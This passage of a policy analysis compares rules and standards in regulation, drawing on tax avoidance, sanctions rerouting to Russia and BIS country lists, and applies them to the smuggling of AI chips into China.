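In 1989, Parliament replaced the 1985 definition with a broader one that depended on whether one company actually exercised control over another. Legislators deliberately refused to define this test further. Advisers responded with 50-50 joint ventures in which, they said, neither partner actually exercised control, and both partners left the venture out of their accounts. McBarnet concludes that people can work around broad principles too, if they treat the law as raw material.

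Broad principles also tend to turn into rules as officials and judges explain them. In the Ramsay case of 1982, British judges disregarded a circle of transactions that created an artificial tax loss, remarking that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes made them last longer and carefully recorded a business purpose in the minutes. BIS faces the same difficulty with "knowledge". If it explained exactly which warning signs amount to knowledge, it would help honest sellers but also show front companies what to hide.

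Regulators may also hesitate to use a broad power. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, set up in 1991, could require accounts to be "true and fair" even if they followed every specific rule. By 2001 it had never used that power against creative compliance. It had used a related standard, requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions, only once, against a small company.

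One reason is that losing a case can permanently weaken the power, and even winning can backfire. In 1981 the British government successfully prosecuted directors of Argyll for including in their group accounts a company they effectively controlled but had not fully acquired. Advisers later defended orphan subsidiaries by citing the case as proof that the strict definitions applied.

The uncertainty may still deter some people. David Tweedie, who chaired the board that wrote the accounting standards, compared the new regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but will keep the crowd alert. McBarnet thinks the deterrent works only for a while, because a power loses its effect if officials never use it. McBarnet relies on interviews and selected cases and doesn't count schemes, so it is hard to say how much avoidance a different law would have prevented.

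### Can a standard be more certain than a rule?

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, thinks the common assumption that rules give certainty and standards give flexibility holds only in simple and stable fields. In complex and changing fields, detailed rules multiply, and someone with a good lawyer can look for the most convenient one.

Braithwaite's *Making tax law more certain* proposes reversing the usual order. The legislature would first write binding principles, including one against avoidance. It would then write perhaps a dozen sets of specific rules for the most common transactions and state that these are examples of how the principles apply. If a rule conflicted with a principle, judges would have to follow the principle.

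Some evidence that vague law can be applied consistently comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for them, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity, while American inspectors worked with more detailed rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, and tested them in a sample of 50 homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team and, without discussing the findings with them, rated it on the same three-point scale.

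The nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had compared notes. For the total score across all standards, the reliability coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.93. Raters can often agree by chance if nearly every home passes. If 90% passed, two raters working at random would both give a pass 81% of the time. But fewer than half of the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. From these results and observations of inspections in both countries, the researchers concluded that Australian ratings were much more consistent than American ones.

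The result probably carries over poorly to chip sales. Australian teams spent an average of 6.5 hours inside a home, while a server maker may see only a buyer's paperwork. Unlike sellers, inspectors also had no sale to lose by giving a bad rating. The agreement was within a state, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states, which would be a bigger problem for resellers spread over many countries. If anything, the study supports giving a vague standard to a small group of trained officials more than to every reseller in the chain.

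A review published by the UK government found that regulators rarely use pure rules or pure goals, and that they commonly add exceptions to rules or guidance to goals. It also found little systematic evidence on how the two approaches compare.

### Objections to standards

Tax law has long had anti-abuse standards, and its critics say that judges apply them unevenly. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, blames tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer but ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which causes inconsistency and confusion. By contrast, *Corporate Shams*, a study in the New York University Law Review, covers more than a century of court opinions that together mark the point where legal planning becomes abuse. The disagreement is partly about how long courts have been applying a standard. A lawyer can predict a good deal from a hundred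 years of cases, but a Malaysian reseller reading the November 2026 rule has almost no cases to go on.

David Duff's *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse rules as notoriously difficult to apply but arguably essential to public trust in the tax system.

A second objection is that uncertainty discourages lawful business. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article about the taxation of financial derivatives, argues that clear lines almost always invite new tax planning, but that this is better than leaving legitimate planners in doubt while egregious abusers often escape. Similarly, a server maker that might lose its right to export over one bad customer has an incentive to turn away a small, unfamiliar cloud company in Thailand, even if the company is honest.

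Standards can also make criminal cases harder to prosecute. Violating US export controls is generally a crime only if done willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A defendant accused of breaking a vague standard can claim to have read it differently in good faith. McBarnet notes that a tax scheme can fail in court without being labeled fraud, and has called creative compliance a kind of "fraud insurance".

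This objection is weaker when somebody lies. If prosecutors are right that Tommy Shad English knew the certificate for the Thai server order was false, they don't have to win an argument about what a standard means. Requiring a buyer to state specific facts, such as the address of the data center and the name of the parent company, gives prosecutors definite claims to disprove. BIS can also generally impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, so the objection matters more for prison sentences than for fines.

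### An illustrative example with three routes

The literature gives reasons to combine a list with a standard, and a small example with invented numbers shows when the combination works. Suppose diverted goods sell for 18 per unit above their lawful price. Smugglers can send them through country A at a cost of 10 per unit, country B at 14 or country C at 20. With no controls, they use A and make 8 per unit.

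The government can put country A on a list, which closes that route. It can also adopt a standard that punishes sellers who should have recognized a diversion. Suppose the standard adds an expected penalty of 5 to every route, for example a 10% chance of losing 50.

| Control | Cost through A | Cost through B | Cost through C | Smugglers' best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 20 | Profit of 8 |
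| List only | Closed | 14 | 20 | Profit of 4 |
| Standard only | 15 | 19 | 25 | Profit of 3 |
| Both | Closed | 19 | 25 | Loss of 1 |

With only the list, smugglers move to B and still make money. With only the standard, they stay in A and accept the penalty. With both, the cheapest route costs 19, more than the premium, so the trade stops.

This result depends on the list closing country A completely, but smugglers might keep using A with false papers, at a higher cost. If listing raises the cost of A from 10 to only 12, the penalty brings it to 17 and the smugglers still make a profit of 1. The combination stops the trade only if listing adds more than 3 to the cost.

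The example also assumes the same expected penalty everywhere. But investigators may seldom look in country B, or its government may refuse to help them. If the expected penalty there is 3, moving the goods through B costs 17 and the trade continues. To stop it, the expected penalty in B has to exceed 4. The alleged plan to buy servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese company illustrates the worry, because sellers may be less suspicious of an order from Japan.

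Either control could work alone if it were strong enough. A penalty above 8 on every route would stop the trade without a list. Listing both A and B would stop it without a standard, since C costs 20, but only until somebody found a route through a fourth country that cost, say, 16. With the standard also in force, that route would cost 21.

Finally, the premium may not stay at 18. If the controls make the goods scarcer, buyers may offer more, and at a premium of 21 smugglers could return to B and make 2. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, so the premium could easily change by this much.

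### Five questions for judging a control

A control on chips can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

1. Does the trade move elsewhere? Closing a route achieves little if the next one costs only slightly more. The history of tax treaties and of sanctions on Russia offers evidence on how readily traders switch.

2. Can a seller know the answer beforehand? Muchmore, in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law, about the facts, and about how the law applies to the facts. A test based on the buyer's ultimate parent leaves a seller unsure mainly about the facts, while "knowledge" also leaves doubt about how the law applies to them.

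3. Can the government prove a violation? Prosecutors need evidence that they can obtain, often from another country, and for a crime they also need to prove the defendant's state of mind. False statements about specific facts make this easier.

4. What does it cost lawful buyers? A license requirement for a whole country burdens every buyer there, including the honest majority. A standard spares them the application, but sellers who are afraid of a penalty may refuse the buyers they know least.

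5. How fast can the government update it? A rule stays wrong until officials rewrite it, which took BIS a year with the H800. In principle a standard applies to a new scheme immediately. However, Britain's accounting standard on substance over form took nine years and four drafts to finish, and courts can take years more to settle what such a standard covers.

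## What happened when sanctions, tariffs and taxes were avoided through third countries?

Economists have measured the rerouting of goods to Russia far better than anyone has measured chip smuggling. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other governments banned many exports to Russia. By the end of 2022, the EU's bans affected more than 2,000 product categories. China, Turkey, India and the countries of Central Asia did not join them. Customs offices record trade by product, partner and month, so researchers could see which routes opened after a ban and how quickly.

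### Telling rerouting from ordinary growth

EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped in 2022. All three share a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from Kazakhstan into Russia with few checks. According to Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*, the boom was far too large to reflect local demand, though the evidence of rerouting was circumstantial. A surge alone doesn't prove rerouting, because a growing economy also imports more.

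*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) used triple differencing to separate rerouting from ordinary trade growth. This method compares trade before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and Russia's neighbors with the rest of the world. Suppose EU exports of sanctioned bearings to Kazakhstan double while exports of unsanctioned furniture grow by 50%. A boom in Kazakhstan would raise both, so the method counts only the extra growth in bearings, which is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, or 33%. If bearings also outgrew furniture by 10% in EU exports to everywhere else, the extra growth falls to 1.33 ÷ 1.10 = 1.21, or 21%.

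*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the statistical version of this calculation, using monthly exports from 2017 to 2023. EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. Exports of the two groups of goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, and the gap opened in April. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

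That estimate probably understates total rerouting. The method subtracts growth in unsanctioned goods as if it were ordinary demand, but many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, which gave traders a reason to send those goods through Kazakhstan too.

Customs records also show that some goods never arrived. When Austria records an export to Armenia, for example, Armenia should record the same shipment as an import. Such records roughly matched before 2022, but the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports then fell by more than 40 percentage points across the three countries. For vehicle parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, it fell from 89–110% to 30%. Overland shipments to these countries can cross Russia, and Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that many goods stayed there. They estimate that 50% to 60% of the rerouted trade went missing. As a check, they ran the same test on EU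 trade with India, which has no land border with Russia's customs union, and found no significant rise in missing goods.

Rerouting through the three countries replaced less than 10% of Russia's lost direct trade. But in more than 450 product categories, the extra exports to those countries equaled more than half of the drop in direct exports to Russia, and for laptops they exceeded the drop. A control can therefore work well on average and still fail for the goods that buyers want most and can carry most easily.

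These methods work best on countries that normally import little from the West. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan bought so little before 2022 that a surge stands out, but Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy so much that a rerouted shipment is hard to detect in the total.

### Battlefield goods from China and Hong Kong

To trace goods through these larger hubs, researchers need records of individual shipments. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, obtained them for Russian imports up to October 2023. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) identified the producer, factory, seller and place of dispatch for "battlefield goods", the product categories that Western governments considered most important to Russia's weapons. The countries that had imposed export controls appear much more often as the producer's home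 country than as the place of dispatch.

| Stage of the trade, January–October 2023 | Share of value in countries with export controls |
|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | At least 43.9% |
| Factory | 20.9% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Last shipment to Russia | 4.8% |

China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE together dispatched 86.2% of these goods. Customs officers in Germany or the United States could have stopped only the few that left from those two countries. A rule based on the producer's technology, such as the American foreign direct product rule, covers more of the trade but has to be enforced much farther from home. The researchers note that some of the trade was legal because the sanctions contain many exemptions.

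The same researchers found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods averaged $932 million a month in 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. A later KSE report, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026), found that the value of imports had fallen by more than half and stayed that low for an extended period.

The figures differ partly because Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data and the complete unofficial records stop after 2023. The later work relies on reports from Russia's trading partners, which have a reason to hide sensitive sales. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that they undercount, and that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the discrepancy, so the true decline may well be less than 50%.

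Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) used Russian customs data for a wider range of goods. Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that had banned their export fell by 60%, while its total imports of the same products fell by 31%. Russia made up part of the loss by buying similar goods elsewhere and part by rerouting. These are different problems for a regulator, because replacing a German machine tool with a Chinese one breaks no German rule.

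China now supplies about 75% of Russia's reported imports of priority goods, up from 25% to 30% before the war. But for processors and other integrated circuits, Hong Kong took over much of the trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, suspect that these are largely Western products passing through Hong Kong. Even so, Hong Kong's monthly sales to Russia of the most sensitive components barely match what Russia used to buy from the Netherlands alone. Russia had unusual trouble replacing advanced circuits, which resemble AI chips more closely than the other goods do.

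By 2025 Russia was also paying China about four times what other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of about 300%. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the figure depends heavily on method. Russia already paid extra in 2021, and its premium over world prices across all suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes a Bank of Finland study with a smaller estimate, in which prices of Chinese export-controlled goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. At a fixed budget, an 87% price rise cuts the quantity a buyer can afford nearly in half, so a control that leaks can still greatly reduce how much the buyer gets.

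### How governments responded

The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan share a list of 50 priority product categories for exporters and customs officers to watch, in six tiers starting with integrated circuits. Direct exports of these goods to Russia have practically ended, but Russia found new suppliers for some tiers, especially the one with bearings and optical parts. Malaysian sales in that tier peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's sales of priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it published figures.

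The EU also tried to stop goods from disappearing on the way to Central Asia. In February 2023 it restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chupilkin and colleagues found that missing trade in those goods then declined relative to unsanctioned goods. Industrial goods, which the EU did not add to the ban until June, did not show the same decline that year. The ban did not end the practice. The researchers think the growing threat of American sanctions on intermediaries also contributed to the decline.

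Since March 2024, EU exporters of priority goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in contracts with buyers in third countries, except close partners such as Japan and the United States. The contracts must provide a remedy for breach, such as the right to cancel, and exporters must report breaches to their national authority. Since December 2024, they have also had to assess the risk of diversion.

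The contract clause helps an exporter who later discovers a diversion, but a front company can simply sign it, as Tommy Shad English allegedly signed the certificate for the Thai server order. The clause's effect on trade is hard to separate from the effect of the United States' threat to foreign banks, which came shortly before the clause began.

In December 2023 an executive order let the US government sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Russia was then turning to India for electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. India's monthly sales of these goods rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury's deputy secretary had reportedly warned India's banking association in July, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the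 threat of sanctions and some to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. China's sales did not collapse in the same way.

Banks can help enforce export controls because they see transactions that a manufacturer doesn't. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) makes banks central to its proposals, and trade data give this approach some support. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of products that are usually sold using letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the shipping documents are in order. The banks involved have to check their customers, but products sold without these letters may differ in other ways too, so the finding doesn't prove that bank checks made the difference.

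Governments have also sanctioned individual companies in third countries. In April 2026 the EU sanctioned 60 more entities that supported Russia's defense sector or helped it avoid sanctions, including some in China, the UAE, Turkey and Thailand, according to Yep.uz's *EU imposes sanctions on two Uzbek companies and activates mechanism against Kyrgyzstan* (2026). The EU added more in July and October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026).

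The trade is too scattered for this approach to reach much of it quickly. In the KSE records for 2023, the largest seller of battlefield goods accounted for less than 2% of the value, and the 15 largest, which include well-known manufacturers such as Huawei, accounted for about 14%. A listed reseller can also reopen under a new name.

Sanctions on Chinese companies also have political consequences. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in May that European governments were reluctant to impose major sanctions on Beijing because they feared retaliation. After the EU's July package, China sanctioned 14 European entities (Chiu, 2026).

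### Banning a product for a whole country

In June 2023, the EU strengthened its powers so that it could ban the sale of a product to an entire third country. It first used this power on April 23, 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. According to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026), the ban covers certain computer-controlled metalworking machines and a category of communications equipment that includes network gear. The EU cited a "systematic and persistent failure" by Kyrgyzstan to stop these goods from reaching Russia.

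The EU's evidence came from trade statistics. Central Asian Light's *EU Applied a Sanctions Mechanism Against Kyrgyzstan for First Time* reports European Commission figures showing that EU electronics exports to Kyrgyzstan had risen 800% and onward shipments to Russia 1,200%. Kinstellar, a law firm, points out that officials could repeat this analysis for other countries. *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the ban is based on the risk of the destination, not of the parties to a sale. Even an honest Kyrgyz factory with good paperwork can therefore no longer buy a German machining center.

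The Kyrgyz foreign ministry complained that the EU had acted even though talks were continuing and Kyrgyzstan had supplied information (Fergana News' *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026)). Two campaign groups asked the EU for a wider ban, covering exports of all key priority goods to Kyrgyzstan (Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026)).

There is little evidence yet of what the ban achieved. Trade statistics arrive months late, and the KSE figures published in July end before it began. The EU has kept finding other problems in Kyrgyzstan. Ismailov (2026), in *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, reported that the July package named three more Kyrgyz companies and a bank. In November the European Commission proposed restrictions on the country's cryptocurrency sector, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС готує «удар»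 по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*. Those measures mostly concern payments and individual firms, so they don't show whether the banned machines have stopped coming.

The EU's ban does not cover Kazakhstan, so goods can still be rerouted through it. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Kazakhstan, not Kyrgyzstan, was the most common destination in suspected schemes through Russia's customs union, and that network gear was one of the main products involved. Sweden and Latvia drove much of the increase in network gear exports, but so did the United States, whose exports the EU cannot ban.

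Traders built new routes within four months of the first sanctions, while the EU took 34 months to use a power it already had. Some of that delay arose because 27 governments had to agree, a requirement that a single agency like BIS does not face.

### Tariffs and tax treaties

Tariff evasion through Hong Kong shows that traders have more incentive to use an intermediary when a rule costs them more. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) compared goods shipped directly to mainland China with goods shipped through Hong Kong. The share sent through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs, even though the detour did not legally reduce the tariff. The pattern held after checks for ordinary trade explanations, such as the services that Hong Kong's traders provide. An intermediary can make it easier to understate a product's value or declare it as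 something else.

Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, much as later researchers did for Armenia. Each additional percentage point in the combined tariff and tax rate was associated with about 3% more evasion. A refused license resembles an extremely high tariff, so a stricter chip control should lead to more attempts to evade it unless it also makes evasion harder.

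Tax treaties are an example of adding a standard to a bright-line rule. Suppose a country taxes the dividends its companies pay abroad at 25%, but at only 5% if the recipient is resident in a treaty partner. An investor from elsewhere can set up a holding company in the partner country, known as a conduit company, and save 20 on every 100 of dividends. Every document can be accurate, so this is avoidance rather than evasion.

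To stop companies from routing income through third countries for lower tax rates, governments first required the recipient to be the "beneficial owner" of the income. But in 2009 a Canadian appeals court let a Dutch holding company with no employees keep the lower treaty rate on dividends from the bus maker Prévost Car. The Dutch company belonged to Swedish and British firms, but it had no legal obligation to pass the money on to them. A company could therefore pass the test by leaving its directors some discretion on paper.

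More than 100 jurisdictions have since signed a convention that adds a principal purpose test to existing treaties. Tax authorities can refuse the lower rate if it's reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless the result fits the treaty's purpose. Weisbach proposed this combination, in which residence still decides ordinary cases. The United States did not sign and relies mainly on detailed tests of who owns the company and whether it does real business.

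An investor can respond to the principal purpose test by giving the holding company an office, some staff and a recorded business purpose. The tax advisers McBarnet described did the same after the Ramsay case. It is hard to tell from investment statistics whether such a company has become a genuine business or only looks like one, so the test's effect is less clear than that of the Russian transit ban.

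### What carries over to AI chips

The tax comparison is weaker than it looks because an investor has to claim the lower rate from a tax authority, which can examine the arrangement, refuse the claim and recover the money years later with interest. A smuggler has nothing to claim after the sale, and a finding that the buyer's main purpose was diversion won't bring back a server that is already in Shenzhen. A similar standard for chip exports needs to work before delivery, when the seller knows least, or carry a penalty large enough to deter people who may never get caught.

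The Russian evidence is a better guide to how quickly chip smuggling would reroute. Chip smugglers have the same reason to look for a new country when one closes, and they might move even faster because their shipments are fewer and more valuable. Other differences could make chip smuggling easier to stop. AI chips have far fewer original sellers than bearings or radio parts. Alleged chip smuggling is also concentrated in two networks, whereas the 15 largest sellers of battlefield goods to Russia had only about 14% of that trade, so blocking one large buyer could have a much greater effect on chip smuggling.

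Serial numbers help too. Customs figures can show that vehicle parts went missing, but not which ones. A server maker can in principle list the serial numbers of the chips it sold to a particular company, and an inspector can look for them. The count of Megaspeed's missing chips was cruder because it compared only totals.

Banning chip sales to Malaysia or Singapore would do more harm than banning exports to Central Asia. Exports to Central Asia are a tiny share of Germany's and Italy's total, as Brookings notes, so banning them costs European industry little. Malaysia and Singapore have large, legitimate data center industries, so a ban there would hurt many honest customers. Their ordinary imports could also hide a diverted shipment, much as Hong Kong's do.

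A missile factory in Russia needs the component itself, so rerouted goods eventually have to cross the Russian border. Rented chips can be used remotely and stay in Malaysia. The exporter's records and Malaysia's import records would then match, and neither of the methods used to find rerouted goods in Central Asia would detect a problem.

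## Do lists of countries stop chips from being rerouted?

Unlike the EU, BIS can change a country list without the agreement of 27 governments. Its list for AI chips covered only China in 2022 and grew to dozens of countries in 2023. In January 2025 BIS extended the list to the whole world, but it dropped the extension before anyone had to comply. Since November 2026 the list has covered the 2023 countries plus five more.

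### From China to three groups of countries

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a license to send advanced AI chips to China or to certain organizations on the Entity List. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wanted to keep China from using the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

The requirement depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy the same chips to use there. BIS later cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of countries outside the controls. At first this was usually legal, since nobody had to lie about who the buyer was.

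BIS responded in October 2023 by extending the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some close partners. From November 17, 2023, it also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

The longer list was a poor guide to smuggling risk because BIS had assembled it from country groups that existed for other reasons. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, was on it because of concerns about missile technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the groups. A seller could generally ship H100s to Kuala Lumpur without a license unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company or was on the Entity List, or the seller knew the chips would go on to China.

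Much of the alleged smuggling used that gap. Megaspeed imported its chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, the servers in the Singapore fraud case went on to Malaysia, and Janford Realtor allegedly sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while the October 2023 rule was in force.

The list may have steered smugglers to those countries, or they may have gone there anyway. The United Arab Emirates offers a rough comparison. It is one of the four main hubs for battlefield goods on their way to Russia, but it doesn't appear in the main chip cases. Smugglers may have avoided it because chips bound for the Emirates needed a license, while chips bound for Malaysia did not. They may also have had better contacts in Southeast Asia. Two networks account for most of the chips allegedly smuggled,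 so one group's habits could explain the whole pattern.

### A license requirement for the whole world

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS tried to leave smugglers no unlisted country to reroute chips through. The rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips, the strongest class, to any country, with exceptions and allowances that depended on the country, the buyer and the amount of computing power.

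Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from certain countries. By 2025 BIS also worried about large clusters elsewhere, since a developer needs many thousands of chips in one place to train the most advanced models. It wanted those clusters in countries with little risk of diversion or misuse.

Eighteen countries besides the United States got the best treatment: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Buyers there generally needed no license, but they had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group.

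The delivery address, the buyer's headquarters and its ultimate parent all had to be in the 18 listed countries, so a data center in Germany with a Swiss owner would not have qualified.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. All other countries fell in between, including Singapore, Malaysia and about 16 members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. Buyers in these middle countries could get limited amounts of chips, with the limits set in TPP. Dividing a limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,832 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

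| Allowance in a middle country | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to the whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

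A "validated" company was one that BIS had approved in advance after an intensive review, on condition that it followed security rules. Its chips did not count against the country's cap. BIS set these allocations about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 favored countries could apply for a broader approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. Approved companies could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

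The caps would have slowed a buyer like Megaspeed. It reportedly imported 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s. Even if all of them had been H100s, that would have been nearly three times what BIS would have licensed for an entire middle country over three years. Megaspeed would have had to apply for validated status, and an official might then have asked why it was importing more chips than its data centers could hold.

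### How far small orders could stretch

BIS didn't want universities and ordinary companies to apply for a license every time they bought a few servers, so it created an exception for small orders. The allowance was 26.9 million TPP for each recipient in each calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP above 35,000, the same allowance comes to fewer than 770 chips.

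A buyer could multiply this limit by using several companies, because it applied to each "ultimate consignee", meaning the company that would own the chips. Ten shell companies could order about 17,000 H100s in a year, and thirty could order 51,000, which is more than the three-year cap for the whole country. The cap would not have stopped these orders, because BIS applied it when reviewing license applications and they needed no license. Each shell could truthfully certify that it had stayed within its own limit, and the deception would come only later, when the chips left for China. This is an example of the threshold-hunting that McBarnet described.

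Still, the exception had safeguards that the October 2023 rule lacked. The seller had to ship directly to the owner, so distributors and their resellers could not use the exception. The buyer had to certify how much it had received that year from all sellers, and the seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days of exporting the chips. Sellers also had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the annual limit.

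Smuggling on the scale of 2025 would have been cumbersome under these terms. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled that year. Buying that many through small orders would have required about 280 recipients to use their full allowances, each with a certificate on file. A few dozen young companies all ordering close to the limit would have stood out, but someone at BIS would have had to look for the pattern, and the agency's outdated technology would have made that harder.

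Chips may have been easier to reroute through the favored countries. Sellers to these countries had to send BIS a buyer's certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege a plan to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. A thousand servers with eight H100s each would total about 127 million TPP, half the threshold, while a thousand with eight B200s each would total at least 280 million and exceed it. So a Japanese front company with no foreign parent could have bought a large quantity of chips without a license and perhaps without BIS knowing.

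### Eighteen months without a new list

None of this was ever tested, because BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had until May 15 of that year to start complying. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months. In the meantime, the countries that mattered most for smuggling again had no license requirement of their own, as had been the case since October 2023.

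In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, in the last weeks before the compliance date. This looks like a rush to beat the deadline, since exporting the servers to Southeast Asia would soon have required a license. But the United States had also just banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, which could have raised demand for smuggled chips.

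Dropping the rule also made it unclear whether Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed a license for the strongest chips. When BIS wrote the rule, it moved that requirement out of its old place in the regulations (*BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*), and it later stopped enforcing the new text. BIS did not settle the question until May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance that the requirement had stayed in force, wherever in the world the Chinese-owned company was (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

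For a year, a lawyer could argue that a reseller needed no license to sell to a Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia. A bright-line rule can be as hard to interpret as a vague standard once an agency has published, suspended and partly replaced it.

### Five countries by name

In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and a control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). It kept an exception the Diffusion Rule had introduced for companies that develop, make or store chips. It also restored the October 2023 list and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

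The one reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for choosing the five countries was that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that determination. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence and did not estimate how much diversion licensing would prevent, compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

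The Megaspeed, Singapore and Florida cases explain the choice of the four Southeast Asian countries, but Brazil doesn't appear in any of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have intelligence about Brazil that it can't publish, or it may have expected smugglers to go there next. The reasoning may not have been BIS's own, since its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

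BIS has made it easier to add countries to the list. The Commerce Secretary can now do so after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and has threatened them with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and penalties for the companies involved. It could in principle list a new transit country within days, faster than the two to four months that traders rerouting goods to Russia needed to build a new route, but it first has to notice the route. Malaysia, for example, featured in smuggling allegations long before it was on a list that BIS enforced.

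The agency also gave smugglers little time to prepare. It announced the rule on November 15 and published it on November 19, and the rule took effect the same day it was published, without a prior request for comments. Only shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months between publication and the compliance date, which was long enough for a smuggler to stock up.

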